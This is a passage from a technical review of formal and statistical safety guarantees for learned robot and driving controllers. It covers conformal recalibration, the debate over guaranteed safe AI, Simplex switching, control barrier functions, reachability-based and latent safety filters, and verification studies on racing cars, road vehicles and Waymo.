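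Suppose pedestrians walk more boldly in front of a cautious car, so that a car keeping a margin of $m$ metres needs a margin of $1 + 0.5m$ metres. If the margin starts at zero, repeated recalibration raises it to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75 metres, and it approaches 2 metres. Each margin below 2 metres is too small for the behaviour it causes. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the margins would grow without limit.

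*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* deals with the unsafe intermediate steps by estimating in advance how much a policy update can change the trajectories, and widening the regions accordingly. Other methods give weaker guarantees. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one method of repeated recalibration converges under certain conditions but does not guarantee coverage after each update. Methods that adjust the limits during use may control only the long-run average error rate, so a car's limits could be wrong throughout a snowy week if they were right often enough in the following months.

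A new city or hospital can break the guarantee even if the policy stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) states that conformal safety guarantees hold only when the system's environment matches the one the data came from. Limits that covered 90% of cases in one hospital might cover 60% in another, and no one could tell from the old data. Gaussian processes and certified approximations are no safer, because stiffer tissue, for example, changes both the function a Gaussian process has to learn and the equations for a certified approximation.

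An engineer can allow for a limited difference between an old hospital and a new one. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between them, a limit with 95% coverage in the old hospital has at least 90% coverage in the new one. Justifying the 5 points without data from the new hospital is hard. Rahaman and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate data for changed environments, and widen their regions to allow for errors in that data. They have tested this in a simulator.

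Recalibrating on site is simpler, but higher reliability requires more data. The method needs at least 9 cases for $\alpha = 0.1$, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of cases and no limit exists. A busy hospital could record 99 operations before it relies on a robot's predictions. Collecting 999 of the same type would take much longer, and by then the robot's software may have changed.

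### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a proof about a model can guarantee in the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from an explicit world model and a safety specification. They consider testing insufficient, partly because conditions can change after testing, as when human drivers get used to driverless cars and might drive more aggressively around them. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

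Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4. Most neural dynamics models in this field belong at level 1.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can also allow people any behaviour within stated limits instead of predicting what they will do, much as RSS does with other drivers. In a simple example, they suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

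$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This is a demanding standard for a car. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and steps of 0.02 seconds, the guaranteed probability is 98% for four seconds but only 74% for a minute. To guarantee 99% for an hour, the model could be wrong at most about once in 18 million steps. The real risk would be lower, since most wrong predictions don't end in a crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument doesn't extend to cars, because a car can kill someone even if its software predicts poorly.

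Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about "rough approximations" of real-world behavior "over short periods of time". In one of his examples, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but this did not prove that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

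Dickson's main reference case is driverless cars, because lives are at stake and companies have invested heavily in them. Yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He adds that precise models need data about the initial state of the world that nobody can collect. Someone must also keep inspecting the physical machine to confirm that it matches the one in the proof, since worn brakes are enough to make a car differ from its model.

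In a comment on the post, Martinez Suñe replied that the approach needs a quantified failure rate, which doesn't have to be zero. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers at greater length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model doesn't have to be exact because a sound over-approximation is enough for a proof. Ammann also considers short horizons useful if the machine can switch to a trusted backup controller when monitoring shows that the model no longer fits.

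This is a good answer to the demand for exact models and complete initial data, since a verifier can start from a range of states. But it doesn't show that the range can be narrow enough to be useful. Ammann's example of a table tennis robot illustrates the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound.

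Ammann recommends the approach for domains that science understands well, and less for problems that depend on the actions of individual people. By that standard, it suits a car's braking system but is a poor fit for a crossing full of pedestrians.

Some critics reject even this narrower claim. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if a real guarantee existed. The second point is mistaken, because a guarantee that depends on a model needs a check that the model still applies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models in some of these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A surgical robot needs only limits on how tissue moves and tears, but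 even these are hard to obtain.

Dickson and Ammann both expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Dickson thinks building the models is the harder problem, and the two disagree about whether AI will help with modeling soon enough. Dickson is probably right about the difficulty of modeling for cars and surgical robots, since a better prover can't measure how much grip a wet road offers.

The 2026 results for learned models are closer to Dickson's prediction than to the original ambition. Ma and colleagues provide a quantified guarantee, as Martinez Suñe said they should, but with their settings it can't exceed 0.83, and it applies to simulated tasks. Samari and colleagues still describe the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system as difficult to quantify, which restricts proofs that use such models mainly to linear systems and special classes of nonlinear ones. Their survey focuses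 on methods that derive guarantees directly from recorded data, without fitting a model first, but these methods also need assumptions about situations missing from the data.

Delgrange's research agenda proposes continually comparing the model with the environment instead of relying on a single proof before use. In one version, the machine keeps every model that fits its data and adopts a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one under all those models. If the safety margin shrinks, the machine collects more data or refines the model. Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods of this type need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces.

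## Checking and overriding actions while the machine runs

Engineers can leave a learned controller unverified and add a simpler component that checks each action just before the machine carries it out. If the action could make a failure unavoidable, the component replaces it. The safety proof then has to cover the check and the replacement, but not the controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. An unverified controller normally operates the machine, with a simple fallback controller on standby. A decision module chooses between them at every time step and can return control to the unverified controller once the danger has passed.

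The proof relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states that satisfy all the constraints and from which the fallback controller always keeps the system within the set. For the car in front of a wall, the fallback is full braking, and the recoverable states are those with $q = 2bd - v^2 \geq 0$. An engineer has to prove that the fallback preserves this set, and the invariant proof given earlier does this for the car.

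The decision module may pass an action only if the machine will still be recoverable at the next check. A common method shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and switches when the machine leaves the smaller set. For the car at 20 m/s with ten checks per second, this gives the same 27 metres as before.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the switch's safety guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can break it. Returning control to the learned controller needs no extra proof if its next action must pass the same test.

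The fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that one aircraft system uses to avoid hitting the ground (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers need not verify the fallback in advance if checks are made during operation, so the fallback can be a neural network too. In simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

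The decision module still needs an accurate model, because it switches too late if the brakes are weaker than it assumes.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch waits until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. Like a barrier certificate, it is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every unsafe state, but a certificate covers one fixed controller, while a control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, give the standard condition for motion that follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. In every state with $h(x) \geq 0$, some available action $u$ must satisfy

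$$\dot h = \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \;\geq\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ gets smaller it must fall more slowly, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. To see why this is enough, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \geq 0$$

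So $e^{\alpha t}h$ never decreases, which means $h(t) \geq e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$. A machine that starts with $h \geq 0$ therefore stays safe. At each time step, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition.

The distance to the wall can't serve as $h$ for a car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The quantity $q$ works. If the car brakes at rate $a$, then $\dot q = 2v(a - b)$, and the condition becomes

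$$a \;\geq\; b - \frac{\alpha q}{2v}$$

With $b = 8$ m/s², $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed at 45 metres but must brake at 2 m/s² or more at 40 metres. The Simplex switch would let it hold its speed until 27 metres and then brake fully.

If $f$ and $g$ come from a learned model, the predicted $\dot x$ may be wrong. Suppose the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the gradient of $h$ has a length of at most $L$. The predicted $\dot h$ is then off by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the filter adds this amount to the requirement:

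$$\dot h_{\text{model}} \;\geq\; -\alpha\, h + L\varepsilon$$

This robust form guarantees that the true $\dot h$ is at least $-\alpha h$. If the true error can reach $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens to $\dot h \geq -\alpha h - L(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$, and $h$ can fall as low as $-L(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)/\alpha$.

### An instrument near a no-go zone

Suppose a surgical instrument is $x$ millimetres from a no-go zone. The controller commands a speed $u$ in mm/s, where positive values move the instrument away from the zone. The instrument actually moves at $u + e$, and the engineer believes that the error $e$ is never larger than 1 mm/s in either direction. With $h = x$ and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robust condition is

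$$u \;\geq\; -2x + 1$$

At 5 mm, the controller may command motion toward the zone at up to 9 mm/s. At 0.5 mm it may not command any motion toward the zone, and at the edge it must command a retreat of at least 1 mm/s. Even with the worst allowed command and the worst error, $\dot x = (-2x + 1) - 1 = -2x$, so the distance shrinks but never reaches zero.

Now suppose that moving tissue drags the instrument towards the zone at 3 mm/s. If the controller always uses the fastest approach that the rule allows, then

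$$\dot x = (-2x + 1) - 3 = -2(x + 1)$$

Starting 5 mm outside the edge, the instrument crosses it after about 0.9 seconds and settles 1 mm inside the zone, where a commanded retreat of 3 mm/s cancels the drag. This depth equals the unexpected part of the error, 2 mm/s, divided by $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ would halve the depth but also let the instrument approach about twice as fast.

The rule also works only if the instrument is free to retreat, which it may not be while holding tissue, and if its measured position is correct. If the instrument is 0.5 mm closer to the zone than the sensor indicates, it can end up 0.5 mm inside the zone even when the speed error stays within 1 mm/s.

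### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A suitable $h$ is hard to find by hand for a complicated machine. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one from the dynamics $f$ and a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

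because the smallest margin occurs either now or later. For the car in front of a wall, $\ell$ is the distance $d$ and $V$ is $d - v^2/2b$. At 20 metres and 20 m/s, $\ell$ is 20, but with braking of 8 m/s², $V$ is −5. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall.

The filter predicts the next state and allows the proposed action if the value function $V$ is high enough there. Otherwise it chooses the action that leads to the highest $V$. If the equation holds exactly, a filter that starts from a state with $V \geq 0$ provably avoids failure. Since $V$ is never larger than $\ell$, no state with $V \geq 0$ is a failure, and the best action from each such state leads to another one.

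The usual exact method stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and $10^{16}$ for eight. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) therefore learned the solution for a vehicle model with eight state variables. They made the friction coefficient an input so that the same filter can work on different surfaces, and ran it on a full-scale car near its handling limit.

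### Latent safety filters

In 2025 Nakamura and colleagues did this calculation in a world model. The latent state replaces $s$, the world model's prediction replaces $f$, and the trained classifier described earlier replaces $\ell$. The latent state in their simulations has 544 numbers, too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its estimate of $V$ by trial and error. All the trials took place inside the world model's predictions, so the robot did not have to cause more real failures.

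Their simplest task has a known exact solution. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle, using an image and its own heading. The learned score classified 97.6% of states correctly and wrongly classified 0.3% as safe. The learned fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 starting states where the exact solution guarantees safety.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. It may push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the learned score turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

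In the Skittles experiment described earlier, the filter failed to prevent four spills, and in three of them only one sweet spilled. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model had not learned how such bags move.

These results are useful, but they do not prove that the robot is safe, because reinforcement learning makes the equation for $V$ hold only approximately, and only in the states that training visits. A proof would have to show that every state where $V \geq 0$ also has $V \leq \ell$ and an action that keeps $V \geq 0$. If the estimate is too high in even one region, the robot can pass the point of no return. Checking these conditions for 544 inputs is far harder than verifying the control loops described earlier.

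The training method adds an error of its own. To make learning stable, Nakamura and colleagues use a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. Suppose a robot is certain to fail in $n$ steps, and its margin is 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The formula gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, so even perfect training would score the doomed robot as safe. At 15 steps per second, 69 steps take 4.6 seconds. Nakamura and colleagues use a threshold above zero, which catches some of these cases, and they acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances.

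### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A latent filter can also fail when the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained on data in which the car never entered a certain forbidden region. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the car teleports to a safe place in the prediction. A filter that learns from such predictions will treat driving into the region as safe.

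Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure, so it steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold using familiar trajectories held out of training.

This guarantee limits how often the filter raises false alarms on familiar data, but not how many hazards it misses, because there are no unfamiliar examples to calibrate on. A filter that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43%, although a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms.

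The filter still reduced failures in practice. In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Timed out | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
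| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With disagreement and random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The version in the last row also reacts to randomness that more training data could not remove. It failed slightly less often but kept the robot from finishing in more than a quarter of the trials. Seo and colleagues also used a real robot playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed. Their filter prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary latent filter did.

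Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state computed from the next camera image. They use the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety score it can find within that radius.

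They tested this on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws under four filters and counted how many failures each prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for a simulated arm, the error can exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run, and this limit holds with a probability of at least 95%. They state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. It also cannot respond until it detects an error, which may be too late if a car loses its grip just before a bend.

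### Certifying parts of a latent filter

Several 2026 papers certify parts of a latent filter, but none certifies a whole filter on a real robot. Mootz and colleagues combine a Simplex-style proof with the conformal threshold described earlier, which limits missed hazards. In their test, a ball rolls through a maze that contains a block, and the fallback is to brake. A state is recoverable if the ball can brake to a stop without touching anything. Refusing an action from such a state is always safe, so the ball can leave the recoverable set only if the filter accepts a hazardous action. On average, the filter accepts at most 2% of hazardous actions.

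They compared filters based on three latent states:

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazardous actions overall, but the first accepted 15% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. The block was visible in the images, and the separate encoder captured it, but the world model's latent state hardly did. With a filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues have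 not yet extended it to actions that a planner proposes.

Missing information can also make a certificate impossible. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) consider a cart that balances a pole on a track. The latent state contains only the pole's angle and its rate of change. They simulate two runs with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and the other with the cart near one end, moving outwards. Both runs produce identical latent states and actions, yet the carts leave the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. The latent predictions are exactly right, so comparing them with later observations, as Cao and Bansal do, would not reveal the danger.

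If the hidden part of the state can do only limited harm, a certificate is still possible. With $h$ as the true safety margin, a suitable latent barrier function guarantees

$$h \;\geq\; -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the latent model's predicted rate of change. The first term is the same kind of margin as in the instrument example. $D$ is the largest possible difference in true safety between states that share a latent state. An engineer has to build both margins into the filter.

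For the cart, $h$ is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. Training 30 small encoders to preserve the cart's position reduced the median estimate of $D$ from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated margins then left a usable safe region for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that had kept the cart on the track. The prediction error $\gamma$ was on average larger for the encoders trained to preserve position, so a low prediction error is a poor sign that a latent state suits a safety filter. The margins were estimated from samples, and the encoders received the true state instead of images.

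Wu and colleagues' filter accounts for uncertainty in the measured state by passing a zonotope of possible states through the encoder and requiring the barrier condition to hold for all of them. In simulation, a quadrotor with a hanging load flew through a gate without a collision in all five trials, compared with one of five when the filter checked only the most likely state. However, they acknowledge that the proof does not yet apply to the quadrotor's actual motion, because the latent model's error is larger than the margin they allow for it.

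The probabilistic planner of Nath and colleagues builds safety margins into the plan instead of correcting actions afterwards. They compared it with a latent filter similar to Nakamura and colleagues'. On a simple task with a limit on one joint's angle, both were safe in every run. In the cube task described earlier, the filter broke the height limit in every run. In the rope task, it avoided the obstacle in 37% of runs, compared with 54% for an ordinary planner without the filter. Nath and colleagues' planner takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow to match the 15 checks per second that Nakamura and colleagues' filter makes.

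## What has been tried on road vehicles

### A racing car steered by a laser scanner

Most of the proofs described so far apply to simulated machines. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then drove the real car through the same kind of corridor. The car runs at a fixed throttle and reaches about 2.4 m/s. A neural network takes lidar distance readings and outputs a steering angle ten times a second.

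A verifier needs a formula for the sensor, and flat corridor walls provide one. If a wall is at distance $d$ and a laser ray leaves the car at an angle $\varphi$ from the shortest line to the wall, the reading should be

$$y = \frac{d}{\cos\varphi}$$

If a wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular travels 4.3 metres to reach it, and a ray at 81 degrees travels 4.8 metres. One degree of uncertainty in the car's heading shifts this distance reading by half a metre, although it hardly affects a ray that points straight at the wall. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls. The verifier has to check every combination of walls the rays could hit, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

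The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide and must stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to round one corner. Ivanov and colleagues cut the strip into slices at most 0.5 cm wide and verified each slice separately. Their lidar has 1,081 rays. With 21 of them, the tool verified 10 of 12 networks, taking one to six hours per slice on average. With 41 rays, it verified one of two networks, apart from 2 of 100 slices that it did not finish within a day. With 61 rays, it verified neither of two networks. The neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the models of the car and the lidar took the rest.

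The real car then drove ten runs with each of the 12 networks in a corridor where most shiny surfaces were covered, and ten more in the unmodified corridor. These are the runs in which it did not hit a wall:

| Networks | Shiny surfaces covered | Unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Lidar faults caused the crashes. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the lidar reports open space where there is a wall. The formula for $y$ does not account for this. In simulation, removing five rays near the corner caused similar crashes. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network to handle such faults.

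They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when reflections are rare. The table gives little support for this, since the two unverified networks did just as well in the covered corridor. The effort needed to verify a network was a better predictor of safe driving. The six networks trained with an algorithm called TD3 all passed with the widest slices, and they were safe in 50 of 60 runs in the unmodified corridor. Of the six trained with an older algorithm, five needed narrower slices or could not be verified, and the group was safe in only 22 of 60 runs. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input is hard to verify, and it probably also performs badly when rays are missing.

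### Checking each plan against what others may do

A public road has far more possible situations than a corridor. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate at least $10^{82}$ for ten other road users and five lanes, even if every quantity can take only 20 values. They therefore verify only the car's current situation, and repeat this each time the car makes a new plan. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an earlier version of this approach in test drives with an automated car.

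In each planning cycle, the software computes every position that other road users could occupy at each future moment. It assumes that their acceleration is limited and that they obey certain traffic rules, such as not reversing in a lane. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user. The software then takes the first part of the planner's intended path and attaches a fallback manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. The car may drive the first part if the space it could occupy along this combined path never overlaps with the space that others could occupy.

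If the car has no new plan by the time it would have to start the fallback, it carries out the fallback. By induction, a car that starts with a verified fallback always has one, provided that everyone stays within the assumed limits. As in the Simplex architecture, the planner does not have to be verified.

The horizon has to be short because the predicted sets grow quickly. If another car can accelerate or brake at up to $a$, its position after $t$ seconds is uncertain by

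$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

With $a = 8$ m/s², the uncertainty in another car's position grows to 4 metres after one second and 64 metres after four, unless that car stops or reaches its top speed first. A gentler fallback manoeuvre increases the uncertainty because the automated car takes longer to stop. At 13.8 m/s (50 km/h), it stops in 1.7 seconds when braking at 8 m/s² and in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². Halving the braking rate doubles the prediction horizon and so quadruples the uncertainty about other road users' positions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, since a longer horizon would make the car too cautious for its passengers and for other drivers.

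Pek, Koschi and Althoff tested their software in one highway and one urban scenario. On the highway, a car in the next lane might cut in, and the fallback was to swerve onto the shoulder. In the city, a pedestrian crossed on a red light 20 metres ahead. A full check took 16 and 14 milliseconds on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a moving car.

Pedestrians in these tests could accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing at the kerb would need 2.3 seconds to reach a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, but a real person can do this in about a second. So the guarantee would not cover a child who runs into the road. A carmaker could raise the limit, but the car would then have to slow down for more people who are only waiting to cross.

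The best-known study of this method is Pek, Manzinger and colleagues' *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). The method guarantees "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Like RSS, it does not rule out crashes that others cause. In simulations of critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the researchers built the virtual environment from data they had collected on drives in Munich, and the software looked three to six seconds ahead.

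Later designs keep the same structure. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to also supply a fallback that is safe under worst-case assumptions. *SanDRA* applies the method to a language model that ranks driving actions, such as "slow down and stay in lane". It uses the highest-ranked action that passes the check, or a fallback if none does.

In SanDRA's six-second simulated highway tests, the way other cars' movements were predicted mattered most. In the densest traffic, an existing language-model driver without a formal check finished 53% of the runs without a collision. With a check against only the most likely movement of each other car, the figure was 73%. With a check against all their possible movements, none of the 90 runs across three traffic settings ended in a collision. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6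 seconds to choose its actions. When the check also enforced three German traffic rules, the car made emergency manoeuvres in about a quarter of all time steps, partly because most runs started with the cars too close together.

SanDRA accepts an action if the set of safe states that the car can reach stays non-empty. But it computes this set with a simplified model of the car that can move in more ways than the real one. An empty set therefore proves that the action is unsafe, but a non-empty set may contain only paths that the real car can't follow. The safety guarantee thus depends on the separately verified fallback. SanDRA has not yet been tested on a real vehicle.

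All of these checks need a correct list of the objects around the car. The sets they predict can allow for an error of half a metre in a pedestrian's position, but not for a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

### Statistical guarantees for a complete driving system

In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) include perception by treating the whole driving system as a black box. They test Interfuser, which led the public ranking for the CARLA simulator at the time. A scenario, such as a car braking ahead, has up to 12 adjustable parameters. Eight describe the weather and the sun, and the others set quantities such as the other car's speed. For each choice of parameters $\theta$, they run the simulation and record the smallest distance $\rho(\theta)$ between Interfuser's car and any other road user. The constraint is that this distance is at least 0.2 metres.

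They then train a small network $f$, with two layers of 50 ReLUs, to predict $\rho$ directly from the parameters. This surrogate replaces the driving system, the sensors and the simulator all at once. On $K$ further random simulations, they measure its largest error $\lambda$. A theorem shows that, with confidence $1 - \eta$, the error exceeds $\lambda$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases if

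$$K \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the values Li and colleagues use, this requires 1,582 simulations. Finally, a network verifier tries to prove that $f(\theta) - \lambda \ge 0.2$ for every $\theta$. If it succeeds, with 99.9% confidence the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of cases.

An engineer could reach the same figure without a surrogate. If 688 random simulations all end safely, the failure rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence, by the arithmetic given earlier for braking tests. Li and colleagues also accept this evidence, as a weaker grade of safety, when the proof about $f$ fails but every sampled run is safe. The stronger grade doesn't guarantee a higher probability of safety, but the surrogate shows which conditions are dangerous, and the method can split the parameters into safer and riskier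 ranges.

Of nine scenario variants, two received the stronger grade for all parameter values. Three received the weaker grade overall, and two of these received the stronger grade for part of their parameter range. The other four had counterexamples, including both variants in which a car cuts in and one in which a car runs a red light. To check the grades, Li and colleagues searched for failures in four of the five variants that received either grade, spending up to two weeks on each. They found no failures in over 11,000 runs of the two variants with the stronger grade. They found six in one variant with the weaker grade, all outside the parameter range that had received the stronger grade.

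The surrogate's errors also exposed faults that ordinary crash tests tend to miss because they check only for collisions. In one braking scenario, $\lambda$ was 8.2 metres, which suggested that Interfuser behaved erratically, and the car did sometimes stop in the middle of the road because of a red light far ahead. In another scenario, it braked for a red light that did not exist.

The results apply to narrow conditions. In the braking scenarios, the car ahead drives at only 2 to 2.5 m/s. The 99% refers to parameters drawn evenly from their ranges, so thick fog counts as much as clear weather. Each variant took about 390 hours on average, nearly all of it spent on simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be applied directly to real roads, where nobody can sample the conditions evenly.

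### World models in commercial cars

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's Foundation Model as a world model. The model combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo adapts it to drive, to simulate traffic, and to look for poor driving in recorded trips, a role Waymo calls the "Critic". These versions are too large for daily use, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them, and one of the smaller models drives the car. The simulator described earlier, the Waymo World Model, builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind.

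In Waymo's cars, a separate layer that the company describes as "AI-based" checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks plans that break a limit or risk a collision. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but Waymo's layer is not purely rule-based, because it also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo says its safety is "proven, not just promised", but its evidence consists of simulation, testing and driving records. Neither of the two Waymo posts reviewed here mentions a mathematical proof about the layer or the driving model.

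Waymo's Foundation Model outputs explicit objects and lanes alongside its latent descriptions, which makes checking easier because a check can use distances in metres. A system that turns camera pixels straight into steering commands provides much less information to check. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models still hallucinate. His argument is sound, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it.

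The shared Foundation Model supplies signals for validating trajectories and also underlies the simulator and the Critic. If it misreads a scene, the validation layer may repeat the mistake. Waymo calls this layer independent but doesn't explain how far that independence extends to perception.

Mobileye has published theorems about safe distances as part of RSS, but they cover the distance rule, not the learned perception that measures the distance. Wayve's generative model GAIA-1 is far too large for today's verifiers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that learned planners in real vehicles often choose only the manoeuvre, while conventional methods plan the detailed path as a safeguard.

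### The driving record and the freeway ban

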